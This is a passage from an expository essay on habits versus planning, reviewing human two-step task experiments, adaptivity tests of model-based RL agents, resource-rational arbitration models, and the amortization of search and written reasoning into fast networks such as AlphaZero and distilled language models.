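In a different experiment, *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) tried to measure stored values directly. They had 17 people make about 200 pairs of choices. The first choice was between two symbols. Each symbol usually led to its own second screen, but 30% of the time it led to the other symbol's screen. On the second screen, people chose again and sometimes won money. The odds of winning drifted slowly during the session.

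Stored values and planning lead to different choices after someone picks symbol A, lands on the screen that usually follows B, and wins. A learner that uses only stored values will pick A again because A came before a win, while a planner will switch to B because B is more likely to lead back to the screen where the win occurred. People's choices showed both tendencies. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two methods to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% on stored values and 39% on planning. The fitted stored values also seemed to come partly from bootstrapping, since the median λ was 0.57, about midway between TD(0) and Monte Carlo learning.

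The 61% may largely reflect confusion about the task. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, gave people more detailed instructions and found little or no remaining influence of simple stored values. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* explains that they had noticed odd results in an earlier version, decided that people had misunderstood it, and rewrote the instructions as a story with causes and effects. They also simulated pure planners with a wrong model of the task, and the standard analysis could misclassify these as a mixture of planning and stored values. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), by the same researchers, had shown that the opposite mistake is also possible, because fairly small changes to the design can make a learner with only stored values look like a planner.

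But another group gave the improved instructions to 59 people and again found a mixture of planning and reliance on stored values, even after leaving out everyone who had failed a question about how the task worked. In a second group of 59, the researchers kept each option in the same position on the screen, and the evidence that people used stored values was somewhat stronger. The two-step task therefore gives reasonable evidence that many people do some planning, and much weaker evidence about how much they rely on stored values. Its measure of that reliance, the score for model-free learning, also agrees poorly with tests of habit. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which this score did not predict whether people would keep working for something they no longer wanted.

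### Artificial agents with a model of the world

Researchers can inspect an artificial agent to find out which of its stored quantities is out of date. *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) adapts the psychologists' test for machines, as Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The agent moves around a space with a goal at each end. At first the left goal gives a reward of 4 and the right goal gives 2, so the agent learns to go left from almost everywhere. The experimenters then cut the left goal's reward to 1 and start the agent close to that goal, behind a one-way passage that keeps it in that area. Finally, they let it start from anywhere. An agent that makes full use of a good model should go right immediately, although it has never gone right since the change.

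The score, called regret, counts the training steps for which the agent still fails to reach the better goal, weighted by how often it fails. In a small grid, a planner that recalculated every value at every step had a regret of zero, while a model-free learner had a regret of about 14,900. A third agent had the same model as the planner but recalculated only the value of the square it was on, and its regret was about 1,700. Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero, a program that had mastered Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a model it had learned. The task was to drive an underpowered car to one of two goals on a hill. With its best settings, MuZero had a regret of about 2,200, against 7,300 for a model-free learner. MuZero did clearly better, but still fell well short of an ideal planner on a very simple problem.

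In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test and gave it to PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn a model of the world from images. Each agent had to move the tip of a jointed arm onto one of two targets. Both learned the original task, but neither adapted when the reward changed.

Wan and colleagues traced such failures to four causes, two of which they could isolate in a grid. Many agents plan only a few steps ahead and use stored values for everything beyond that. If the agent updates those values only for the places it visits, it can learn that the left goal is nearly worthless and still have high values stored across the rest of the space. Wan and colleagues think this is part of MuZero's problem. Other agents use a model that predicts several steps at a time. Its predictions depend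 on the agent's old behaviour, because where the agent will be in two steps depends on what it does in between. The successor representation has the same weakness. In van Seijen and colleagues' grid, an agent with a model that predicted five steps ahead learned a single task faster than one with a one-step model, but its regret after the change was about twenty times as high.

The failed planners in the grid did worse than a model-free learner that had not adapted at all. The model-free learner kept heading for the left goal and collected 1 point. The planners, which had a mixture of new and old values, mostly wandered back and forth and collected nothing.

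The models in PlaNet and DreamerV2 were also wrong. These agents train their models on a large store of past experience. When Wan and colleagues left the old experience in the store, DreamerV2's model kept overestimating the reward at the left target, since most of its data came from before the change. When they cleared the store, the model learned the correct reward for the left target but lost its predictions for everywhere else, because neural networks tend to forget what they are no longer trained on and the new data came only from near one target. So a planner can also act on stale information, and it then behaves just like an agent with stale values.

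Researchers have since found ways to avoid this dilemma. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), agents discarded old experience only from the part of the space where they had new experience. Both PlaNet and DreamerV2 then adapted, and DreamerV2's model predicted the new reward of about 1 at the changed target and stayed accurate elsewhere. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports another method that lets deep agents adapt.

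## When it pays to use a stored value instead of planning

An agent could avoid stale values by planning every decision from an up-to-date model of the world, but planning takes time and effort, and it would usually only confirm the choice the agent was about to make anyway. Researchers who study resource rationality ask how an agent should act when that time and effort are taken into account. They conclude that it should accept some mistakes, because thinking hard enough to avoid them all would leave it worse off.

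### Two rules

Suppose the agent in the corridor has learned to head for the key, and the start's other exit leads to a coin worth 3. On any given day there is a 5% chance that someone has emptied the chest. A notice at the start lists the chest's contents, but the agent needs two seconds to read it and work out what it means for the route. The agent normally earns 0.1 points a second, so planning costs it 0.2 points. If it doesn't plan and the chest is empty, it misses the coin and loses 3 points. The expected loss from trusting the stored value is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 points. That is less than planning costs, so the agent should go straight to the key. In general, planning pays only if

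chance that the stored choice is wrong × loss if it is wrong > cost of planning.

Over 100 days the agent would make about five useless trips and lose 15 points, while reading the notice every day would lose 20. The agent therefore does better using the stored value, even though it is wrong on those five days. If the coin were worth 8, the expected loss would be 0.4 points a day and the agent should read the notice, even though the key and the chest are the same. The rule also assumes that planning always gives the right answer. A planner that caught only half the mistakes would get half the benefit.

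A similar rule covers whether to train a stored policy in the first place. Training pays only if

number of uses × saving per use > cost of training.

If training uses up 50 points, and each trip then saves 0.2 points of planning but loses 0.15 through mistakes, the agent gains 0.05 points a trip and needs 1,000 trips to recover the 50. Without the mistakes, it would need 250. If someone rebuilds the corridor every 500 trips, so that the agent has to train again, it should keep planning. Storing a plan makes sense for the driver who takes the same road home every evening, but not for the shopper who plans only once how to get chocolate.

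Real agents don't know these quantities in advance. Psychologists and neuroscientists have proposed several models of arbitration, the process that determines whether planning or stored values control a choice. The models differ mainly in what they estimate.

### Trusting the more certain method

In the 2005 model by Daw and colleagues, a rat has both a planner and a store of values. Each estimates how good an action is and how uncertain that estimate is. For each action, the rat uses the more certain estimate. It then chooses among the actions, favouring those with higher estimates.

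With either method, the rat starts out ignorant and stays somewhat uncertain, because the world may have changed since the rat last experienced it. Planning makes better use of each experience, since one new fact about the food immediately affects the value of everything that leads to it. But each step of the search adds some error, because the rat cannot explore all the possibilities. Stored values take many trials to spread back from the food, as in the corridor, but looking one up adds no error.

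Daw and colleagues simulated the task in which a rat presses a lever and then collects food from a tray. Early in training, the planner's estimates were more certain for both actions. Later, the stored value became more certain for pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food, but the planner's estimate remained more certain for visiting the tray, which is one step away. In a version where pressing a lever earned one food and pulling a chain earned another, each action got less practice, so the planner kept control of the lever press too. These results match the main findings in rats, which keep pressing for unwanted food after long training on one lever but not when they have had two responses to choose from. The evidence about the tray is weaker, because in the experiment that Daw and colleagues compared with their simulation, the difference was significant only when data from several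 groups of rats were pooled.

On this account, relying on a habit is consistent with rational choice, because planning and stored values serve the same ends and the habit takes over when it is likely to be more accurate. But in this model, neither the time that planning takes nor the size of the reward affects which method is used. If every reward became five times as large, the uncertainty of both methods would grow by the same factor, so the choice between them wouldn't change.

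### Comparing information with time

Rats at a fork in a maze often pause and look from one path to the other before choosing, and they do this much less after long training. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, treat the pause as time spent planning, which the rat could have used to earn rewards. In their model, the store holds a range of possible values for each action, with a probability for each. The agent then decides whether to plan in four steps:

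1. It considers what it would gain from learning an action's true value. The gain is zero unless the news would change its choice. If its favourite action turned out to be worse than the runner-up, the gain would be the runner-up's value minus the favourite's true value. If another action turned out to be better than the favourite, the gain would be that action's true value minus the favourite's stored value.
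2. It averages these gains over all the possible true values, weighted by their probabilities. The result is the value of perfect information.
3. It works out the cost of planning by multiplying the time planning takes by the average reward it has been earning per second.
4. It plans if the information is worth more than the time, and otherwise uses the stored value.

In the corridor example, learning that the key's exit leads to nothing would gain the agent 3 − 0 = 3 points. There is a 5% chance that the exit leads to nothing, so reading the notice is worth 0.15 points on average. Reading takes two seconds, in which the agent would normally earn 0.2 points, so it should use the stored value. If it normally earned only 0.05 points a second, it would give up only 0.1 points and should read the notice. An agent should therefore rely more on stored values when rewards are coming quickly.

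Keramati and colleagues simulated the lever task with 40 or 240 training trials and then made the food poisonous. After 40 trials the agent was still planning, and its chance of pressing the lever fell at once to 50%, the same as for the other action. After 240 trials it kept pressing. It had stopped planning after about 100 trials, because the stored values of the two actions were so far apart that new information was unlikely to change its choice. During the test, no food arrived, so the average reward fell and the agent gave up less reward by taking time to plan. The stored values also moved closer together, and eventually the agent started planning again and adapted.

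If a rat has two levers that give equally good foods, Keramati and colleagues expect it to keep planning, because the stored values overlap however long it practises. If one food is much better, they expect a habit to form. In the 2005 model, it makes no difference how close the two values are.

The simulated agent kept working for poison because its check on whether to plan used only the stored values, which contained no information about the poison. Keramati and colleagues point out that spoken instructions could cause a similar problem by changing how much information a person's planner has without affecting the check. Tolerating stale values is therefore rational only if the agent has a roughly accurate estimate of how often its stored values are wrong, and that estimate may also be out of date.

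### Planning part of the way

An agent can also plan a few steps ahead and use stored values for whatever comes after. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call this "plan-until-habit". If the agent looks k steps ahead, the value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏQ_stored(s′, a′)

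The r terms are the rewards the agent foresees on the way, s′ is the state where it stops looking ahead, and a′ is its best action there. The agent relies entirely on stored values when k is 0 and plans completely when k is large enough to reach the end of the task.

Suppose the agent in the corridor knows that the chest is empty, but its stored value for the key is still 10. If it looks one step ahead from the start, it foresees no reward on the way to the key and adds 0.9 × 10, which gives 9. If it looks two steps ahead, it reaches the empty chest and gets 0. So an agent with a correct model can still pursue a worthless key if it doesn't look far enough ahead.

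Keramati and colleagues tested 30 students on a longer version of the two-step task. The students made two choices in a row, and each choice led to its usual next screen 70% of the time and to another screen otherwise. One of the four final screens held a reward, which stayed there for about five trials and then moved. Half the students had 2 seconds to make each response, and half had 0.7 seconds.

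A student's first choice after a win depends on how far ahead they plan. Suppose the first choice leads to its usual screen, the second choice leads to an unusual one, and the student wins. A student who plans all the way should switch first choices, because the other one is more likely to lead back to the reward. A student who plans only one step ahead should repeat the first choice, because it usually leads to the screen from which they went on to win. If the first choice had led to the unusual screen and the second to its usual one, both planners should switch, and only a student relying entirely on stored values should repeat the first choice.

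The students with less time showed weaker signs of complete planning after wins (p = 0.011) and after losses (p = 0.027). They showed stronger signs of one-step planning after wins (p = 0.034) but not after losses. In both groups, a mixture of complete and one-step planning explained the first choices best, and adding pure habit did not improve the fit. With only 15 students in each group, the size of these effects is uncertain. Time pressure may also have made complete planning impossible, so the students may not have weighed whether it was worthwhile. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, extended the theory to cover which branches an agent should explore as well as how far.

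### How much planning earns

If people weigh the benefits of planning against the time and effort it takes, they should plan more when it earns them more. The standard two-step task is a poor test of this. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) simulated players who ranged from using only stored values to only planning, and found that planning made almost no difference to their winnings.

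They traced the weak relationship between planning and reward to five features of the task. The odds of winning stayed between 25% and 75%, so the options seldom differed much. The odds also drifted slowly enough for stored values to stay fairly accurate. A planner's first choice led to the intended screen only 70% of the time. Both second screens offered two options, so either screen usually had a fairly good one. A single win or loss gave little information about the odds. Changing any one of these features had only a small effect, but changing all five strengthened the relationship between planning and reward by a factor of about 230.

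Each round of the new version began on one of two screens, each with a pair of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flew to the red planet and the other to the purple one. Each planet gave between −4 and 5 points, and the amounts changed quickly. A planner that has just done well on the red planet knows which ship to take from either screen. A learner that has only stored values has learned about the ship it took, but not about the equivalent ship on the other screen.

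Kool and colleagues analysed 381 people, who each played 125 trials of one version of the task. They estimated a planning weight for each person, from 0 for someone who used only stored values to 1 for a pure planner. In the standard task, someone who never planned could expect to earn 0.52 points a trial, and a pure planner only 0.002 points more. Over the session, that difference comes to a quarter of a point, or a quarter of a cent at the rate the researchers paid. In the new task, a pure planner could expect to earn 1.25 points a trial and someone who never planned 0.58, a difference of about 42 cents over the session.

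People who relied on stored values in the standard task therefore gave up almost no reward. The median planning weight was 0.27 there and 0.48 in the new task, which suggests that people planned more when planning earned more reward. But other features of the new task might have prompted the increase, such as the risk of losing points or each ship always going to the same planet.

### Raising the stakes

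A better test changes only what planning is worth. In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017) multiplied the rewards by five on randomly chosen trials and told people the stakes at the start of each trial. One experiment used the spaceship task, in which planning earns more reward, and the other used the standard task, in which it doesn't. If high stakes make people think harder whether or not planning helps, they should plan more on high-stakes trials in both tasks.

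In the spaceship task, the median planning weight rose from 0.65 at low stakes to 0.87 at high stakes (p = 0.002, with 98 people). In the standard task, the median rose from 0.17 to 0.31, but the change was not reliable across the 100 participants (p = 0.63). The difference between the two experiments was significant (p = 0.014). People in the standard task had still noticed the stakes, because their choices became less random when more money was available.

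This is the best evidence here that people plan when planning is worth the effort, but the average effect was modest, and estimating it depends on a fitted model of how people choose. The result also counts against the 2005 model, in which larger rewards do not affect which method is more certain. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) argues that the 2011 model cannot immediately explain the result either, because it relies on uncertainty about the stored values. But larger rewards should make information more valuable in that model. If the agent applied the fivefold increase to its stored values before checking whether to plan, and the reward it gave up by taking time to plan stayed the same, it would plan more often.

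The effort of planning should matter as well as the benefit. In another experiment, Kool, Gershman and Cushman gave 98 people some trials with a single choice between three spaceships and others with an extra choice before it. The rewards were the same on both kinds of trial. *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol* reports that people planned less when it took more steps. This fits the rule, although people might also have tried to plan the longer trials and failed. By contrast, a brain-imaging study of a different task, *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, found that people planned more as the task became more complex. They went back to stored values only when the task was both complex and uncertain. Complexity can increase both the benefit of planning and the effort it takes, so it can lead people to plan more or less.

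### Deciding whether to plan

One objection to these models is that working out whether planning is worthwhile is itself a calculation, and the agent would seem to need another calculation to decide whether to do that one, and so on without end. In the 2011 model, the agent avoids this regress by always doing the same quick check. Keramati and colleagues think the check takes much less time than planning because it uses a formula and requires no search. But the agent still has to do the check before every decision, and Kool and colleagues object in their 2018 chapter that a demanding check would defeat the purpose of saving effort.

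One proposal is that the agent learns from experience which method to use. For each kind of task, it records the average reward it has earned by planning, minus a penalty for the effort, and the average it has earned by using stored values. It then uses the method with the higher number, without working out what it might learn by planning this time.

Suppose a person would give up 1 point a trial to avoid the effort of planning. By the 2016 estimates, planning gains 0.67 points a trial in the spaceship task and 0.002 in the standard task, so it isn't worth the effort in either. When rewards are five times as large, the gains become 3.35 and 0.01, and planning is worthwhile only in the spaceship task. People in the stakes experiments showed this pattern, but they also planned a good deal at low stakes, so many of them would presumably have given up less than 1 point to avoid the effort.

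Planning seems to use working memory as well as time. People also need working memory for other things, so planning is more of a burden when they are busy. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to keep two numbers in mind on some trials of the two-step task. On those trials, they relied heavily on stored values and showed almost no sign of planning. This is also why the driver is more likely to take the old turning while talking to a friend.

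Learning when to plan ends the regress, but it creates another stored value that can become outdated. An agent that did badly when it first tried planning may give planning a low value and stop planning. It will then never find out that its model has improved, just as the agent that switched to the coin never found out that someone had refilled the chest. To avoid this, it has to plan occasionally even when planning doesn't seem worthwhile.

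Language models that can write out their reasoning before answering face a similar choice. An immediate answer relies on what training has stored in the network, while written reasoning uses more computation on each question. Developers can train a model to choose between them by rewarding correct answers and subtracting a small penalty for the length of the reasoning. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and 1,000 words of reasoning subtract 0.1. If reasoning of that length would raise accuracy from 95% to 98% on one type of question, the average gain of 0.03 points is smaller than the penalty, so training favours an immediate answer. If it would raise accuracy from 40% to 70%, the gain is 0.3 points and training favours reasoning.

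A model trained in this way has a stored tendency to reason about questions that resemble those on which reasoning improved its score, so it does not have to calculate the benefit of reasoning for each new question. But it may answer too quickly when a hard question looks like an easy one. Its training also determines whether it considers the stakes. If every correct answer earned 1 point, training gave it no reason to think longer about the dose of a medicine than about an equally difficult quiz question. To change that, developers would have to penalize mistakes about medicine more heavily in training.

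### When stored values should give way

If an agent uses stored values to save computation, it should use them less when mistakes become more serious or thinking becomes easier. The driver might take the old turning on an ordinary evening, but should be much less likely to do so when rushing a child to hospital. This lets us test whether saving effort explains why someone still pursues a former means. If a miser knows that he will die without a doctor, has plenty of time to think, and still won't pay, saving effort does not explain his behaviour.

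The stakes experiments test only part of this prediction. They show that people plan more when more money is at stake, but no participant was pursuing a means that had lost its purpose. A direct test would be to train people until they kept pressing a key for a snack they no longer wanted, and then vary the penalty for pressing it. If saving effort explained the habit, people should stop once the penalty was large enough to make thinking worthwhile.

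If they kept pressing even then, pressing would not necessarily have become an end for them. People find it easier to act when they might win something and to hold back when they might lose something, even when the opposite response is correct. Psychologists call these tendencies Pavlovian biases. In *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases*, Algermissen and den Ouden tested 55 people, who responded more slowly when the stakes were high but were no better at overcoming the biases. Nobody holds back for its own sake in such a task, so some automatic behaviour can persist at high stakes even if the person doesn't value it.

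## How search and reasoning are trained into fast policies

An agent can store the results of planning so that it doesn't have to repeat the work. AlphaZero, a successor to the Go program AlphaGo, searches through possible continuations during training and teaches a network to pick the same moves immediately. Similarly, developers of language models train them to give directly the answers they first reached through written reasoning. Unlike the agent in the corridor, which never worked out why the key was worth having, these systems work out reasons, at least in some form, before training a network on the conclusions.

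### Copying solutions or improving scores

*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives a general mathematical description. Each problem has a context x, such as a robot's position and speed. A possible solution y might be the force to apply at each joint. An objective f(y; x) scores that solution in that context, with lower scores being better. The best solution, y\*(x), is the y with the lowest score.

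An amortized method uses a trained network ŷ_θ(x), with adjustable numbers θ, to predict y\*(x) instead of searching for it each time. In one of Amos's examples, the network solved 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

There are two main ways to train the network, and each minimizes a different quantity:

L_copy = E_x ‖y\*(x) − ŷ_θ(x)‖²

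L_score = E_x f(ŷ_θ(x); x)

E_x is the average over the training contexts. The first loss requires solving the training problems beforehand, and the network then learns to approximate those solutions. The second loss needs no solutions, because training changes θ to lower the cost of the network's own outputs.

Suppose a robot has to steer around a pillar straight ahead, and going left (−1) is as good as going right (+1). If half the solutions in the data go left and half go right, a network trained to copy them by minimizing squared error will output their average, 0, and the robot will hit the pillar. Copying also penalizes errors of the same size equally, even if one is harmless and another causes a crash. A network trained on the score would avoid the pillar because hitting it lowers the score, but it could get stuck on a poor route if every small change made the route worse.

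With either loss, the trained network usually runs without using the objective. Amos calls such a network fully amortized. A semi-amortized model does use the objective, typically to improve a learned guess in a few steps. It can therefore correct an outdated guess, but this takes extra computation each time.

Actor-critic methods often train the policy using the critic's value as the score, so an error in the critic's stored values can become an error in the policy as well.

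### Learning from search

Copying needs a supply of good solutions, and a program can produce its own by searching. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, call their method expert iteration. The expert is a slow tree search and the apprentice is a fast network. They improve each other in a cycle:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which supplies a varied set of positions.
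2. The expert searches ahead from each position and usually finds a better move than the apprentice would have played.
3. The apprentice trains on the expert's choices.
4. The improved apprentice guides the next round of searches towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger too.

Anthony and colleagues tested this on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Their basic search ran 10,000 simulated games before each move. A network trained to copy that search played about as well without searching, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When a network guided the search, it beat the basic version in 97% of games, compared with only 56% when the number of simulations was doubled instead.

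They also trained one network to copy the move the search chose and another to copy the share of simulations it spent on each move. Both networks predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the one trained on the shares was about 50 rating points stronger, enough to win roughly 57% of games against the other. The shares indicate how close the decision was, so the network can learn to be accurate where the choice matters most.

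AlphaZero uses the same cycle. In Silver, Hubert and colleagues' *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), a single network takes a position and produces a probability p_a for each move a and a value v, its estimate of the final result. The search favours moves with a high probability, a high value or few visits so far, and it uses v to judge the positions it reaches. It then reports π_a, the share of its visits that went to each move. The network's training minimizes

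l = (z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result of the game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The first term moves the value towards the actual result. The second moves the probabilities towards the search's shares. The third, with a small constant c, keeps the network's adjustable numbers from growing too large.

Suppose a position has three moves and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search then makes 100 visits and divides them 20, 75 and 5, because the second move turned out better than it looked. The middle term of the loss is about 1.12. Training lowers it by moving probability to the second move, and it reaches its minimum of about 0.69 when the probabilities match each move's share of the visits. The next search from a similar position starts with the highest probability on the second move and can spend more of its visits on the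 positions that follow it.

*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes both methods as versions of policy iteration, in which an agent repeatedly improves its current policy and then learns the improved version. Search improves the policy by looking several moves ahead instead of one.

The value v is trained directly on the result of the game, as in Monte Carlo learning. But the search uses v to evaluate positions, so the move probabilities depend partly on stored values. If v is too high for some type of position, the search will favour moves that lead there, and the network will learn to play them. Later results should lower v again, as long as training continues.

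### Conclusions without the reasons

Suppose a search ranks a rook move highest because it wins a pawn five moves later, whatever the opponent does. The search tree contains the five moves and the replies that failed to save the pawn, but the network's training target contains only one number for each legal move. Anthony and colleagues mention the targets' small size as a practical advantage. Each takes up well under a kilobyte, so many computers can run searches in parallel and send back the results using little bandwidth.

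The target would be the same if the rook move were good for some other reason. If someone changed the rules so that the rook could no longer take the pawn, a new search would immediately take this into account, but the network might keep favoring the rook move until it had trained on new searches. AlphaZero normally searches again before every move, which can correct the error, but a network running without search has no such correction.

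Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues built a chess player of this second kind in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches, rate every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This gave them 15.3 billion ratings, which would have taken a single process 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the ratings. The largest version had 270 million parameters. It plays by rating each legal move and choosing the one with the highest rating, with no search.

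This network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs, though it was still weaker than Stockfish. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it had not simply memorized the answers.

One of the network's weaknesses was that its training ratings didn't show how many moves a forced checkmate would take. Whenever Stockfish found one, Ruoss and colleagues recorded a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three and a mate in five got the same rating. The network also had no memory of its earlier moves, so it could start on one winning plan and then switch to another. As a result, it sometimes drew or even lost games it should have won easily. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose the move whenever both the network and Stockfish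 rated all of the network's top five moves above 99%.

Each of those ratings was correct, since every such move led to a winning position, but the ratings contained no plan for finishing the game. Part of the problem was how the researchers recorded the data, and ratings that counted the moves to checkmate might have helped. The network also tended to draw by repetition, because its input was only the current position, which doesn't show whether that position has occurred before.

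### From written reasoning to direct answers

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to give a language model's direct answers the benefits of written reasoning. System 2 is psychologists' name for slow, deliberate thinking, and System 1 is their name for fast, intuitive thinking. The researchers had a model reason about each question several times and kept the questions on which its answers mostly agreed. They then trained the model to give those answers without the reasoning. This required no correct answers from people, so the training would also have taught the model to repeat any mistake it made consistently.

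This worked for several methods of reasoning, including one that helps a model ignore biased or irrelevant information in a question. Sometimes the direct answers were better than those the model reached by reasoning. But it failed for mathematics problems that needed a chain of steps, as The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models fails* reported.

One likely reason is that a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on reasoning, explains that each extra token gives the model another pass through all its layers, and that the text also stores interim results. A direct answer gets far fewer passes. The survey also describes experiments in which models solved hard problems after writing only dots in place of meaningful steps. Written reasoning is therefore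 not always a record of why the model gave its answer, and a model that learns to skip it may lose less of the justification than it appears to.

Later work had more success with mathematics. *Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) used two copies of the same small model, a teacher and a student. The teacher was given the question and some or all of a piece of written reasoning, while the student was given only the question. As the student wrote its answer, training moved its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. The student learned to write as though it had already done the reasoning.

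On school mathematics problems, a student that had to absorb all of the reasoning improved from 86% to about 92%. The teacher, which was the same model reasoning at length, scored 94% but used 2,300 tokens, about eight times as many as the student. The student's answers were still nearly 300 tokens long, about the same as before training, so it was probably still doing some of the working in them.

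The second task was to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. A student that had to absorb all the reasoning scored 12%, down from 29% before training. Students that absorbed 30% to 70% of the reasoning and wrote out the rest scored about 96–97%, better than the teacher's 92%. Kalwar and colleagues conclude that the model cannot fully absorb the reasoning for this task.

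But their comparison with a simpler method complicates this. When they trained the model on correct answers alone, it solved 89% of colouring problems like those in training, answering directly in only about 70 tokens. On two sets of harder problems, it solved 11% and 26%, while the original model could solve 45% and 62% by reasoning. It solved no school mathematics problems and wrote until it reached the length limit.

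The results of reasoning can also be stored outside a network's weights, as written advice or programs. In *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026), a coding agent read records of a model's past attempts at a type of task and wrote roughly a hundred lines of advice, which the model then received with each new task. This gave most of the benefit of long reasoning with 2.7 to 6 times less output, although one of the two models did worse on one of the four types of task. *Program Distillation* (2026) turns what a model can do into ordinary programs that run without the model. People can read the advice or program, change a line that has gone out of date, and write down the reason for each instruction. Current methods don't let people do any of this with a network's weights.

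### Language models trained by reinforcement

When developers reward a language model for correct answers, they often use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If two answers out of eight are correct and score 1 point each, while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Training then weights every token in the correct answers by +0.75 and every token in the wrong ones by −0.25. GRPO usually divides these weights by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

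Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic, so it learns no values for intermediate states. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens gets a single penalty, so the model does not learn which tokens caused the mistake. Over many answers, steps that appear more often in correct ones still become more likely. The policy's weights store what was useful in training as a tendency to take certain steps. Other methods, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually train a critic.

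This affects how far an argument based on TD learning applies to language models. Suppose the agent in the corridor learned by comparing groups of four walks. If two walks went to the chest and earned 10 and two went to the empty room and earned nothing, the chest walks would beat the average of 5, so the agent would become more likely to head for the key. But it would not store a value for the key. Under TD(0), value spread from the key to the side door. That could not happen here, because walks that began at the door and stopped at the key would all earn nothing.

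An agent trained by group comparison could also take longer than one with a critic to respond when someone empties the chest. The critic predicts a reward, and when none comes, the negative TD error makes the agent less likely to head for the key. Group comparison only scores each walk against the group's average, so if all four walks go to the empty chest and score 0, nothing changes. Suppose the other exit leads to a coin worth 3 but the agent heads for the key 99% of the time. About 96% of its groups will contain no walk to the coin, and it will learn nothing from them. It will eventually switch, but only after it happens to try the coin often enough. Developers can speed this up by using larger groups or making the agent explore more.

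Language models may not store a value for each useful state, so an explanation of how they come to pursue former means shouldn't depend on it. A model trained with GRPO could still keep doing something that had lost its purpose, perhaps for longer than a TD learner would. But it would be harder to argue that the model valued what it was doing, because GRPO doesn't estimate how good each intermediate state is. The model might have developed such an estimate internally, but researchers would have to look inside it to find out. Some developers also give individual reasoning steps their own rewards.

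### Planning inside trained networks

A network can learn to plan, which blurs the contrast between planning and stored policies. Millidge raised this possibility in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, suggesting that for some problems, the best way for a network to predict the solution may be to work it out. But he thought it would be hard for a network to do much internal search if it had a fixed number of layers and no way to repeat a step or explore branches.

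In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for planning in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine trained much like AlphaZero. They ran the network without search on about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve but a weaker version could not. In each puzzle, they examined the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's second move.

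They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then replaced its internal activity for one square in the first run with the activity for that square in the second. If the output changed a lot, the network had been using information about that square. The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activity in one of the later layers had an average effect large enough to cut the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in the test would typically have cut it only to about 37%. A simple classifier could also identify the player's second move from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy.

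This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult puzzles, but it doesn't establish that the network does so in ordinary positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network could use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, but how it did so varied greatly from position to position.

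Leela's network learned by copying a search, but *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found planning in an agent trained only by model-free reinforcement learning. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. Simple classifiers could predict from the agent's internal activity which squares it would later step on and which way it would push each box. Together, these predictions formed routes from the boxes to the targets. They became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving, as we would expect if it was using the time to plan.

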